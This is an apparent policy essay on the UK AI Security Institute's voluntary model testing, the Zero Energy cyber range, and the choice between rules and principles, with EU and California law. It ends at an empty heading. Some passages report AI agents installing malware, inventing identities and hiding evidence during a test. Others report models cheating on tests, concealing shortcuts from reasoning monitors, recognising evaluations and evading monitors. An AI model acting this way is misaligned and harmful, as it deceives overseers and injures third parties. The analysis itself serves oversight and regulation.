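At that point AISI had published detailed performance tests of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had reported on 22 others without naming them. It has since become more open, and during 2026 it published reports on the hacking abilities of models it named, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

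It is hard to judge the pace of the institute's testing from the government's headline figure. Narayan gave the same total, more than 30 models, in October 2025 and April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament.

A developer knows how its own model did, but if AISI reports on competitors anonymously, the developer cannot tell whether its model's six hours of resistance to attack is better or worse than theirs. Knowing that AISI found a fault does not help much either. By January the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested, so none would have passed a test that required testers to find nothing.

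### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack. This one, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

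Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route that its designers had planted for an attacker to find. It had separate zones for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password. AISI told it to obtain the hash of the research zone's main administrator password and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on this kind of system an intruder can use it to log in.

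| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in every 20 tries. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected the test network to defeat every model released in 2026, so even a 78% success rate would be very high. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

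The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The set-up also had a fault. The simulated router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still needed to find a way to log in. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will test models from both outside and inside the network.

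Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed, and noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC thought the range was probably better defended than many real company networks, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

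The NCSC advised organisations that might be attacked to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Neither the NCSC nor AISI could order OpenAI to do anything about its models, and GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on public sale for two weeks.

### How the result relates to OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI measured what the two models could do, and OpenAI supplied the threshold used to classify the results. OpenAI explained in August that a model can reach Critical under its framework in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

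Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second route. The models received only a goal, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI said this supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. The test provides much less evidence about the first route, because it used one simulated network and that route concerns many real critical systems.

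Even the second route depends on how a developer interprets its wording. Irregular, a private testing company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model beat a hardened network every time. Both findings can be right, because the two testers built different targets and there is no official definition of "hardened". OpenAI could have insisted that a hardened target have human defenders on duty, which would have excluded Zero Energy. It chose the more cautious reading, and had rated Astra Critical months before AISI published its result.

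OpenAI also decided how to respond to the rating. It strengthened Astra's safeguards and sold the model to the public. In April, Anthropic had responded to a similar worry by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public, because the model might find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Both choices were lawful in Britain. AISI's measurements could inform them, but the government had not told either company which response it expected.

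### What officials told MPs in October

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed to the committee that the whole regime was voluntary for now, according to Infobae.

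When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it said that the aim was not to label any system "safe" and that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Three years later, the institute had the same role, though its staff had far more access and experience.

The same day, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. He said the misuse of AI that most concerned him was its potential to transform biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that the two statements together were all people needed to know.

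Byrne (2026) had already complained to de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that MPs had asked to meet AISI in July and that the request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months. Because AISI keeps many of its results private, MPs' questions are one of the few ways to find out how well the arrangement works.

### Why AISI might do better without a pass mark

AISI's defenders can argue that companies share more with a tester that cannot punish them. Anthropic gave the institute unfinished safeguards and internal security information, and a company might share less if the same officials could use that material to block a launch. The argument is plausible but hard to test, and it is weaker where the law gives companies little choice about sharing. Banks, for example, give confidential information to supervisors who can penalise them.

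The institute can also work fast. In April it published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A body that had to issue a formal decision and defend it against an appeal would probably have taken longer.

AISI can change its methods as soon as it finds a problem with them, and in 2026 it found several. Models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. They could also solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a model might be judged safe in a test that allowed only a little but not in one that allowed more. Before April, no publicly released model had completed an earlier and easier test range called The Last Ones. If ministers had made that range the official pass mark in the spring, they would have needed a new one by the autumn.

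The most serious problem arose during one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, when AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident in August and changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute described further security changes on 1 October.

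That response was quick and did not need a new regulation. The incident also gave developers a reason to want some fixed rules for AISI's testing. A company that sends AISI a model without safeguards relies on the institute to contain it, and the company will be named in the headlines if the model gets out.

A developer that wants to know what counts as passing cannot learn it from AISI's tests. Suppose AISI breaks a model's safeguards in six hours. The developer repairs them, and a second attempt takes twelve. The developer now knows that the repair helped, but not whether twelve hours is enough. It could spend another month on improvements while a rival launches a model whose safeguards last three hours, and AISI would not fail either developer.

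The questions developers asked in February 2024, about how long tests would take and what a fault would mean, have thus been only partly answered. OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected that AISI and its American counterpart test differently, according to Raconteur. If one institute finds a serious weakness and the other does not, the company cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from its model or from the testing method.

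If AISI set a pass mark for models, buyers could easily assume that a product built on a passing model was safe too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argues that tests of an underlying model reveal very little about the safety of products built on it. A model might pass AISI's tests and then do harm in an app that gives it access to a customer's bank account.

### Disputes over access, from 2024 to Mythos 5.1

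Some companies were slow to keep the promise they made at Bletchley Park. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. That May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any company that refused and publish its reasons, according to Rowe. Naming companies is a mild penalty, but it would at least have shown them that the government regarded testing as an obligation.

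AISI's access to models then improved. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview.

Washington first showed that it might interfere on 12 June 2026, when the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their release. The commerce department lifted the order in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*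 (2026) called the American approach volatile and said it undercut work on AI safety around the world.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for selected American organisations. AISI did not receive it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

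People have explained the decision in different ways. Anthropic said that only American organisations had the model, which is more a description of the decision than a reason for it. De Zoete told MPs the same in a letter that The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes.

Politico gave a fuller reason later in the month, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that, according to an American official, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

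American pressure is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't by itself explain why AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Americans may have finished reviewing Astra by then, or the companies may have interpreted the request differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* raised the possibility that Anthropic had made a one-off decision rather than adopted a policy. It also quoted an American lawyer, Preston Byrne, who blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but the official who spoke to Politico gave a security reason.

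On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had worked for weeks with the American government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described the news as reversing a White House ban. But ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan did not list all the models it was testing.

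### What testing is worth when Washington can interrupt it

Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has no major frontier developer under purely British control, so whether companies meet a British expectation to submit their models depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

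Even a developer that is willing to cooperate can face conflicting requests from the British and American governments. For example, it might plan to launch a model on 1 October and promise AISI three weeks of testing before then. The White House might then ask it not to give AISI the model until an American review ends on 28 September. The developer could delay the launch, cut AISI's testing to three days or cancel the testing. The British government has not published any guidance on which it would prefer. A legal duty to submit models would strengthen the British demand, but it would not remove the conflict with the American one.

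A developer that does not want AISI to test its models can blame the US government, and outsiders will struggle to tell which of the two made the decision. Customers and investors will also struggle to interpret a missing AISI report, because it could result from a company's recklessness, a diplomatic dispute or the UK government's silence about what it is testing.

AISI can still do useful work after an interruption. It can test a model once it is on sale, and it doesn't need a foreign government's permission to examine a model whose files anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. But developers can't change their safeguards as easily after release, and AISI may not have the unprotected versions and internal data that made tests like Zero Energy possible.

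American reviews do not give developers a clearer standard to meet in the meantime. By September, the Trump administration had declined to publish its own framework for AI security, and groups on both the left and the right had written to ask for it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

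## How specific a safety expectation should be

A government that tells developers what it expects must choose how precisely worded its expectations should be. Lawyers were debating that choice long before frontier AI existed, over subjects such as liquor licences, bank charters and pilot retirement. They have not found that precise wording is always better. How precise an expectation should be depends on what it covers, how often people will have to apply it and how soon it will go out of date.

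Legal scholars often call a principle a "standard". They do not mean the technical standards that standards bodies publish.

### Clarity, ease of use and fit

In 1983, Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University, proposed a way to compare vague rules with exact ones. American agencies were facing complaints about both. One judge had stopped a liquor board from refusing more licences until it explained in writing what its "public interest" test meant. Another court had warned the communications regulator that inflexible rules with no procedure for exceptions raised legal difficulties.

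Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, separated three qualities of a rule that people tend to lump together as "precision":

- transparency: its words have a settled meaning that everyone who uses it accepts
- accessibility: people can apply it to a real case without too much effort
- congruence: people who follow it do what its author wanted

In everyday terms, these are clarity, ease of use and fit. They often conflict, as Diver showed with the example of pilots. An official wants each pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents that pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The official could write any of these:

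1. Nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after turning 60.
2. Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
3. Nobody may fly one if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

The age limit, which American regulators had used since 1959, is clear and easy to apply. But it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe ones fly. The ban on "unreasonable" risk seems closest to what the official wants, but two examiners could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would take a lot of work.

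Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots would be vague, and one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying. A law that covers every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power has the same strengths and weaknesses as the age limit.

Diver also described an experiment for comparing drafts, though he thought it would be expensive and would capture the three qualities only roughly. Researchers would give a sample of the rule's users the same hypothetical cases. The users' agreement with one another would measure clarity, their agreement with the rule's author would measure fit, and the time they took would measure ease of use.

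AISI could test a draft risk threshold before publishing it by having ten evaluators apply it to the same test results. If they split five to five on whether a model had reached the threshold, the wording would be unclear. The wording would be clear but wrong if all ten agreed that the model had reached the threshold but the officials who wrote it considered the model harmless.

More exact wording usually takes more work to write, because drafters have to gather more evidence and settle disagreements that a vague phrase would have hidden. It is usually easier to apply, and people are more likely to obey it, unless it becomes so long that they struggle to find the part that concerns them. It also changes the mistakes officials may make, from misapplying a sound idea to faithfully applying a bad one.

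These effects vary by duty. Diver expected clear wording to suit harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals. AI incidents are also easy to hide, since a developer may be the only one that knows its agents broke out of a test. A fixed reporting deadline would leave the developer less room to argue that it was still investigating.

Rules for licensing decisions usually need looser wording, because officials must predict how someone will behave in a complicated setting. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires the same kind of prediction, even in a country that does not license models. One law could therefore sensibly combine a strict reporting deadline with a more flexible test for release. Diver called general claims about the best degree of precision "inherently suspect".

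He also observed that agreement becomes harder to reach as more people with different values take part, so large groups tend to settle for vague wording. That may help explain why the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed, left each company to set its own thresholds.

### How many releases would justify a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, treated the choice between the two mainly as a question of cost. He distinguished them by when someone works out the details. Whoever writes a rule settles the details before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. If the law bans only "excessive speed", a court decides what that means after someone has driven fast.

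Whoever writes a rule works out what the law requires once, whereas under a principle each company has to estimate it, and officials may have to work it out again for each dispute. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write and less to apply, and a rule becomes more attractive the more often people will use it.

The comparison fits in one line:

*n* > *F* ÷ *s*

Here *n* is the number of cases during the rule's useful life, *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, and *s* is the saving each time someone applies it.

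The following figures are invented. Writing an exact pre-release check costs £4.5 million more than leaving a broad principle in place, because officials must pay biologists and programmers to design the check and try it out. The check then saves £0.3 million per release, since developers spend less on legal advice and officials spend less time judging each company's own method. It breaks even at the fifteenth release (4.5 ÷ 0.3 = 15) and saves money after that.

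With 20 releases a year, the result depends on how long the check stays useful:

| Useful life | Releases | Total saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10 | £3 million | £1.5 million loss |
| Nine months | 15 | £4.5 million | Breaks even |
| One year | 20 | £6 million | £1.5 million gain |
| Two years | 40 | £12 million | £7.5 million gain |

A life of six months is realistic for some AI tests, as AISI's experience with The Last Ones suggests.

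The number of releases is also uncertain. AISI had tested more than 30 models in its first two and a half years, or about 12 a year. At that rate, the hypothetical check would have to stay in use for 15 months to break even. It would break even much sooner if it also applied to every minor update, but developers would then have to run a full biological test even after a small change, such as adjusting a chatbot's tone.

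Making tests cheaper to revise also helps. If officials could update an existing test for £1.5 million, each new version would pay for itself after five releases, or three months. That is one reason to keep test scores out of an Act of Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, also recommended leaving thresholds and evaluation metrics largely to expert bodies because the technology changes too fast.

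The formula includes administrative savings, but the wording of a duty also affects how safely companies behave. Kaplow pointed out that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A principle that is clarified only after the event may influence them less. After a biological attack, a court's explanation of what the developer should have done would come too late for the victims.

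A badly fitting rule can cause losses greater than its savings. Suppose that, in every 100 releases, the exact check misses one dangerous model that a supervisor using judgement would have caught, and that each miss costs £50 million. The average loss is £0.5 million per release, more than the £0.3 million saving, so no number of releases would justify the rule. If the supervisor missed more dangerous models than the check did, the rule would be worthwhile even for a handful of releases.

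*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when officials settle the detail as separate choices. AISI could publish a long test in advance that carefully distinguishes between cases, and a court could ask one crude question afterwards. AI's complexity alone is therefore a weak reason to delay writing rules, though people who defend principles often cite it. A better reason is that officials do not yet know which test works and may find out more easily in a year.

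### A biological-weapons check written four ways

Most people would agree that a developer should check for help with biological weapons before it releases a model. A government could write that expectation at four levels of detail, which this table illustrates with invented wordings.

| Wording | What the developer learns | What a checker can verify | How a company could comply without improving safety |
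|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim:** "Before release, take appropriate steps to prevent meaningful help with biological weapons." | Which danger concerns the government | That the company took some steps, but not whether they were appropriate | Ask the model twenty obvious questions, record its refusals and stop |
| **Required process:** "Before release, describe the likely attackers, test the model with and without safeguards, bring in outside biologists and publish the findings." | Which steps to take and which records to keep | Whether each step took place, when, and who carried it out | Choose a lenient outside tester and allow two days |
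| **Named test:** "Before release, run version 3 of the official biology test and report the score." | What to run | The score, by running the test again | Report an alarming score and release the model anyway |
| **Numerical pass mark:** "Release the model only if no more than one of 200 attempts by official testers gets usable help." | What result it needs | The number of successful attempts | Block the requests that testers are known to use and leave similar ones open |

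The aim leaves the most room for evasion, but it also covers dangers that nobody foresaw. If a new model could operate laboratory robots for an inexperienced user, the aim would apply immediately, while an official test made up of written questions might miss the problem.

A required process gives outsiders more to examine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows what a large developer's process can include. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers who might misuse the model and how, whether the model has reached capability thresholds, further tests with fixed questions, and testing by independent outsiders. It also covers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on them.

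A checker could confirm that each of those parts was present and still not know whether the model was safe enough. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the report's 217-page length but complained that many of its scores came with no way to interpret them. Google also said in its summary that it could not rule out that the model had reached various risk thresholds. If the law required only a process, Google could comply by publishing that uncertainty and releasing the model.

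A named test makes it easier to compare companies, because their models all answer the same questions. Developers want to know what the test contains, but if officials published every question, companies could train their models to refuse exactly those questions. Publishing some questions might also help attackers. Officials could instead publish practice questions and keep the real ones private, so developers would know what kind of test to expect.

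The pass mark depends on the word "usable", so a biologist still has to decide whether a half-correct answer would help an attacker. A model could also pass 200 attempts by luck. One that gives usable help in 2% of attempts would do so four times in 200 on average, but it would still have about a 9% chance of doing so at most once and passing.

A developer with unlimited tries could exploit that. If it submitted the same model ten times, unchanged, and the testers made 200 fresh attempts each time, it would have about a 61% chance of passing at least once. Officials could limit the number of tries, but they would have to define when a revised model counts as a new one. They might also have to specify how skilled the testers must be and how long they may spend. Each addition would make the rule harder to cheat but also harder to use, like the pilot tables.

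### How a good score can hide bad behaviour

An exact rule does harm if it requires a practice that turns out not to work. Two findings from late 2026 illustrate how easily that could happen with AI.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use monitoring systems to check it for signs of trouble. A natural-sounding rule would be: "Train models not to plan shortcuts in their written reasoning." A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by changing a program's tests so they no longer detect a fault.

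*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An inspector who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. But the monitoring system would have become less useful, because the model's reasoning contained less about the shortcuts that remained. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

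Some exact rules would be consistent with the finding, such as one forbidding developers to penalise written reasoning. But the evidence comes from one developer's training run, and the method may affect other models differently. Google also applied the penalty by mistake, so officials would have to decide whether an accidental breach should lead to a fine or only a duty to report and correct it. To detect breaches, they would need access to training records, which AISI currently receives only if a developer agrees.

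The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. The 96% figure does not prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved better when tested. thezvi wrote that Gemini 4 Argon also recognised tests much more often than an earlier Google model, and that the evidence on whether this changed its results was mixed.

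Even so, a pass mark would be much harder to interpret. A rule might allow misbehaviour in at most 1% of cases, and a model might behave perfectly in all 1,000 test scenarios. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Zero failures in 40 scenarios would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer would still be entitled to release the model, because its official failure rate would be 0%.

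Supervisors with more freedom could respond by making the next scenarios more realistic or by examining how the model behaves in its developer's offices, without waiting for a rule change. But a government could also require developers to report how often a model suspected a test and what it did when it suspected nothing. That requirement would still be useful after AISI replaced the scenarios.

The reported rate of suspicion might not remain useful forever, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. According to thezvi, Argon could often get past systems that monitored its written reasoning when it had a motive to, although this made it worse at hard tasks. If later models could do so without performing worse, a low reported rate would be little evidence that they had not suspected a test.

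### Beginning with principles and adding rules

These problems are a reason to settle some details later, when officials know more. In *From Principles to Rules*, a book chapter written mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments first require developers to follow broad principles for safe development and release, with regulators and independent outsiders closely supervising how each company does so. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise, and over time they would probably replace more of the principles with rules.

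Schuett and colleagues accepted that some requirements could be specific rules from the start. They tested their approach on the nine areas of practice that the UK government published before the Bletchley Park summit. For each area, they asked how specific the requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it.

The biological-weapons check could become more specific in stages. In the first year, the law would require developers to prevent their models from giving meaningful help with such weapons, and a regulator would examine how each company tried to do so. It might find that three developers had used outside biologists and two had not, and that the biologists had found faults the companies' own staff had missed. It could then make outside testing compulsory. After comparing several tests, the regulator might require a particular one, and it would set a pass mark only if scores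 on that test predicted what happened in practice.

Each published decision would also help later developers. If the regulator explained why two days of outside testing were too few for one model, other companies would know to allow more. Such decisions can give a principle much of the clarity of a rule before anyone rewrites the law.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
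2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are in the best position to invent better practices.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

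The National Cyber Security Centre advises treating older cyber-risk analyses as out of date, which supports the first point. Google's discovery about written reasoning slightly supports the third, because an outsider without access to the training run could hardly have made it.

Some AI safety practices are no longer new. Britain's AI cyber security code has become a European standard, so the government has a detailed text to start from if it wants to make basic security compulsory, but nothing comparable exists for loss of control. A single date for moving from principles to rules would therefore be too late for some practices and too early for others.

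The assumption about uncertainty needs more scrutiny, because developers have complained about uncertainty since February 2024. Although they can afford lawyers, an unclear duty can still lead a company to spend money on the wrong precaution, or to postpone an important one until officials say what they want. A growing company with one compliance officer would cope less well with an unclear duty than OpenAI.

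Trusting developers to invent good practices is also in some tension with believing that their incentives conflict with the public interest. Both can be true, because the people who best understand a model may also have the most to gain from releasing it early, so close supervision is essential to the proposal. If a government passed the principles but left out the supervision, companies would gain the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommend without the checks meant to accompany it.

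### What close supervision would require

Britain has not taken the first step in the sequence. Its five principles do not bind developers, and AISI supervises them only with their consent. To follow the proposal, Parliament would have to create a binding duty and give a public body the power to enforce it.

That body would need access to the same information as the developer. A model's final score gives little indication of whether the company ran the test ten times or trained the model to avoid particular questions. The supervisor would need the power to demand earlier results, training records and versions of the model without safeguards. It would also need to speak to the staff who ran the tests, including those who disagreed with the decision to release.

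A supervisor would need the confidence to say that an impressive-looking effort was not good enough, and the power to act on that judgement. Without specialist staff, it might accept a developer's 200-page report because of its length. It would also have to treat rival developers alike. If it let one company release a model after two weeks of outside testing and made another wait for six, it would have to explain how the second model differed.

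The staff need not be large. If five officials spent six weeks on each of 20 releases a year, the work would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time employees. But four releases in the same month would require 20 people at once. The government would also have to recruit people who can argue with a frontier developer's biologists and programmers, and it would often compete with job offers from the same companies.

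AISI has the technical expertise, but the legal powers over particular uses of AI currently belong to existing regulators, many of which lack that expertise. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators start work on AI. The institute also warned against turning AISI into a regulator, because companies might then stop trusting it as an independent technical body. The supervisor that Schuett and colleagues have in mind might therefore have to rely on AISI's findings, and its decisions would be limited by AISI's access.

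### Why critics want exact duties sooner

Critics of vague duties worry that the developer is usually the first to decide what a principle requires. The developer also holds most of the evidence a regulator would need to prove it wrong, so a careless company may reasonably bet that it will escape punishment, as in the two-company game.

The leading developers have retreated from their promises to pause, which gives critics some reason for concern. If the law had required each company only to "manage severe risks appropriately", each could have argued that its new policy still complied. A duty to pause at a stated capability would have made the change much harder to defend, but a badly chosen threshold might have forced a company to stop unnecessarily.

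Vague duties can also fail when a regulator tries to enforce them. Diver cites a 1980 case in which an Oregon dental board had no grounds to revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct". The law did not define the phrase, and the board had never written a rule against what the dentist had done. British courts would apply different law, but a frontier developer could afford to argue that it had not been warned.

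The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies, favored precision in the 1970s. It urged the securities regulator to turn its interpretations into rules "to the maximum feasible extent" and made similar recommendations to agencies responsible for immigration, parole and banking. Those agencies handle many similar cases, and Kaplow would also expect rules to work best under those conditions. A regulator with 20 model releases a year has fewer similar cases to learn from.

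Another worry is that the detailed rules may never follow. Ministers have been putting off legislation since 2024, saying they need to understand the risks better. Companies that have built their procedures around a loose principle will also have reason to resist a stricter version. To reassure critics, the government could include a deadline in the law for the regulator to publish detailed rules or explain to Parliament why it is not ready.

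Schuett and colleagues can reply that an exact rule written too early would have given companies an easier target. A developer can quickly pass a poor test and then cite the result when someone raises a danger the test did not cover. This argument is persuasive for pass marks on loss of control, where experts still disagree on what to measure. It is much weaker for a reporting deadline, a minimum period of access for AISI or a requirement to publish a safety report by the day of release. Officials can check whether developers meet those requirements by comparing dates, without first solving alignment.

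The weight to give the critics therefore depends partly on whether the regulator can supervise companies closely. A regulator with full access and expert staff can make use of a broad duty. A small office without them would do better to enforce a few exact duties that it can check, even though companies may treat these as a box-ticking exercise.

An expiry date would reduce the danger of locking in a bad test. Parliament could let a regulator set a pass mark that lapses after twelve months unless the regulator renews it. With the invented figures used earlier, the test would break even after nine months. But the regulator would have to start work on a replacement well before then. At that point it would have seen perhaps five or ten releases and could not yet know how well the first test had worked.

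## How the European Union and California specify developers' duties

The European Union (EU) and California both have laws in force for frontier developers, but they specify different things. The EU wrote a few broad duties and then had experts draft a code that spells them out in detail, much as Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and add rules. California specified what developers must publish and by when, but let them decide what their safety frameworks contain.

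### Broad duties and a detailed code in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below this threshold.

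A developer could not tell from those four duties how soon to report an incident or what a risk assessment should contain. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.) The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. In outline, a developer that follows it must:

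1. write a safety framework that divides each risk into measurable levels, based mainly on what a model can do, and sets precautions for each level
2. look for risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
3. analyse each risk by testing and modelling, and bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available
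4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if they are not
5. apply safeguards and protect the model weights from theft
6. send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale
7. make named people responsible, keep records and go on monitoring the model after release

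The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property.

The code specifies the form of a risk threshold but not its level. For example, one developer might stop when a model helps novices complete three of ten steps towards a weapon, and another might allow six. Both thresholds have the right form because they are measurable. The Seoul commitments didn't specify the level either, but under the EU's law an official reads each developer's reasoning and can challenge it.

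### What a company gains by signing

Companies must meet the four duties whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that refuses to sign must show that it complies by other means, and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

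When the duties took effect in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta's objection shows that more detail does not always mean more certainty. A detailed document can add to a company's doubts if the company believes the law requires less than the document does. Mistral signed, although it had not yet published the framework it promised in Seoul. It evidently found an explanation of how to meet a legal duty more attractive than another promise not tied to one, though it also had more reason than most to cooperate because its home market is in the EU.

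### Enforcement since August 2026

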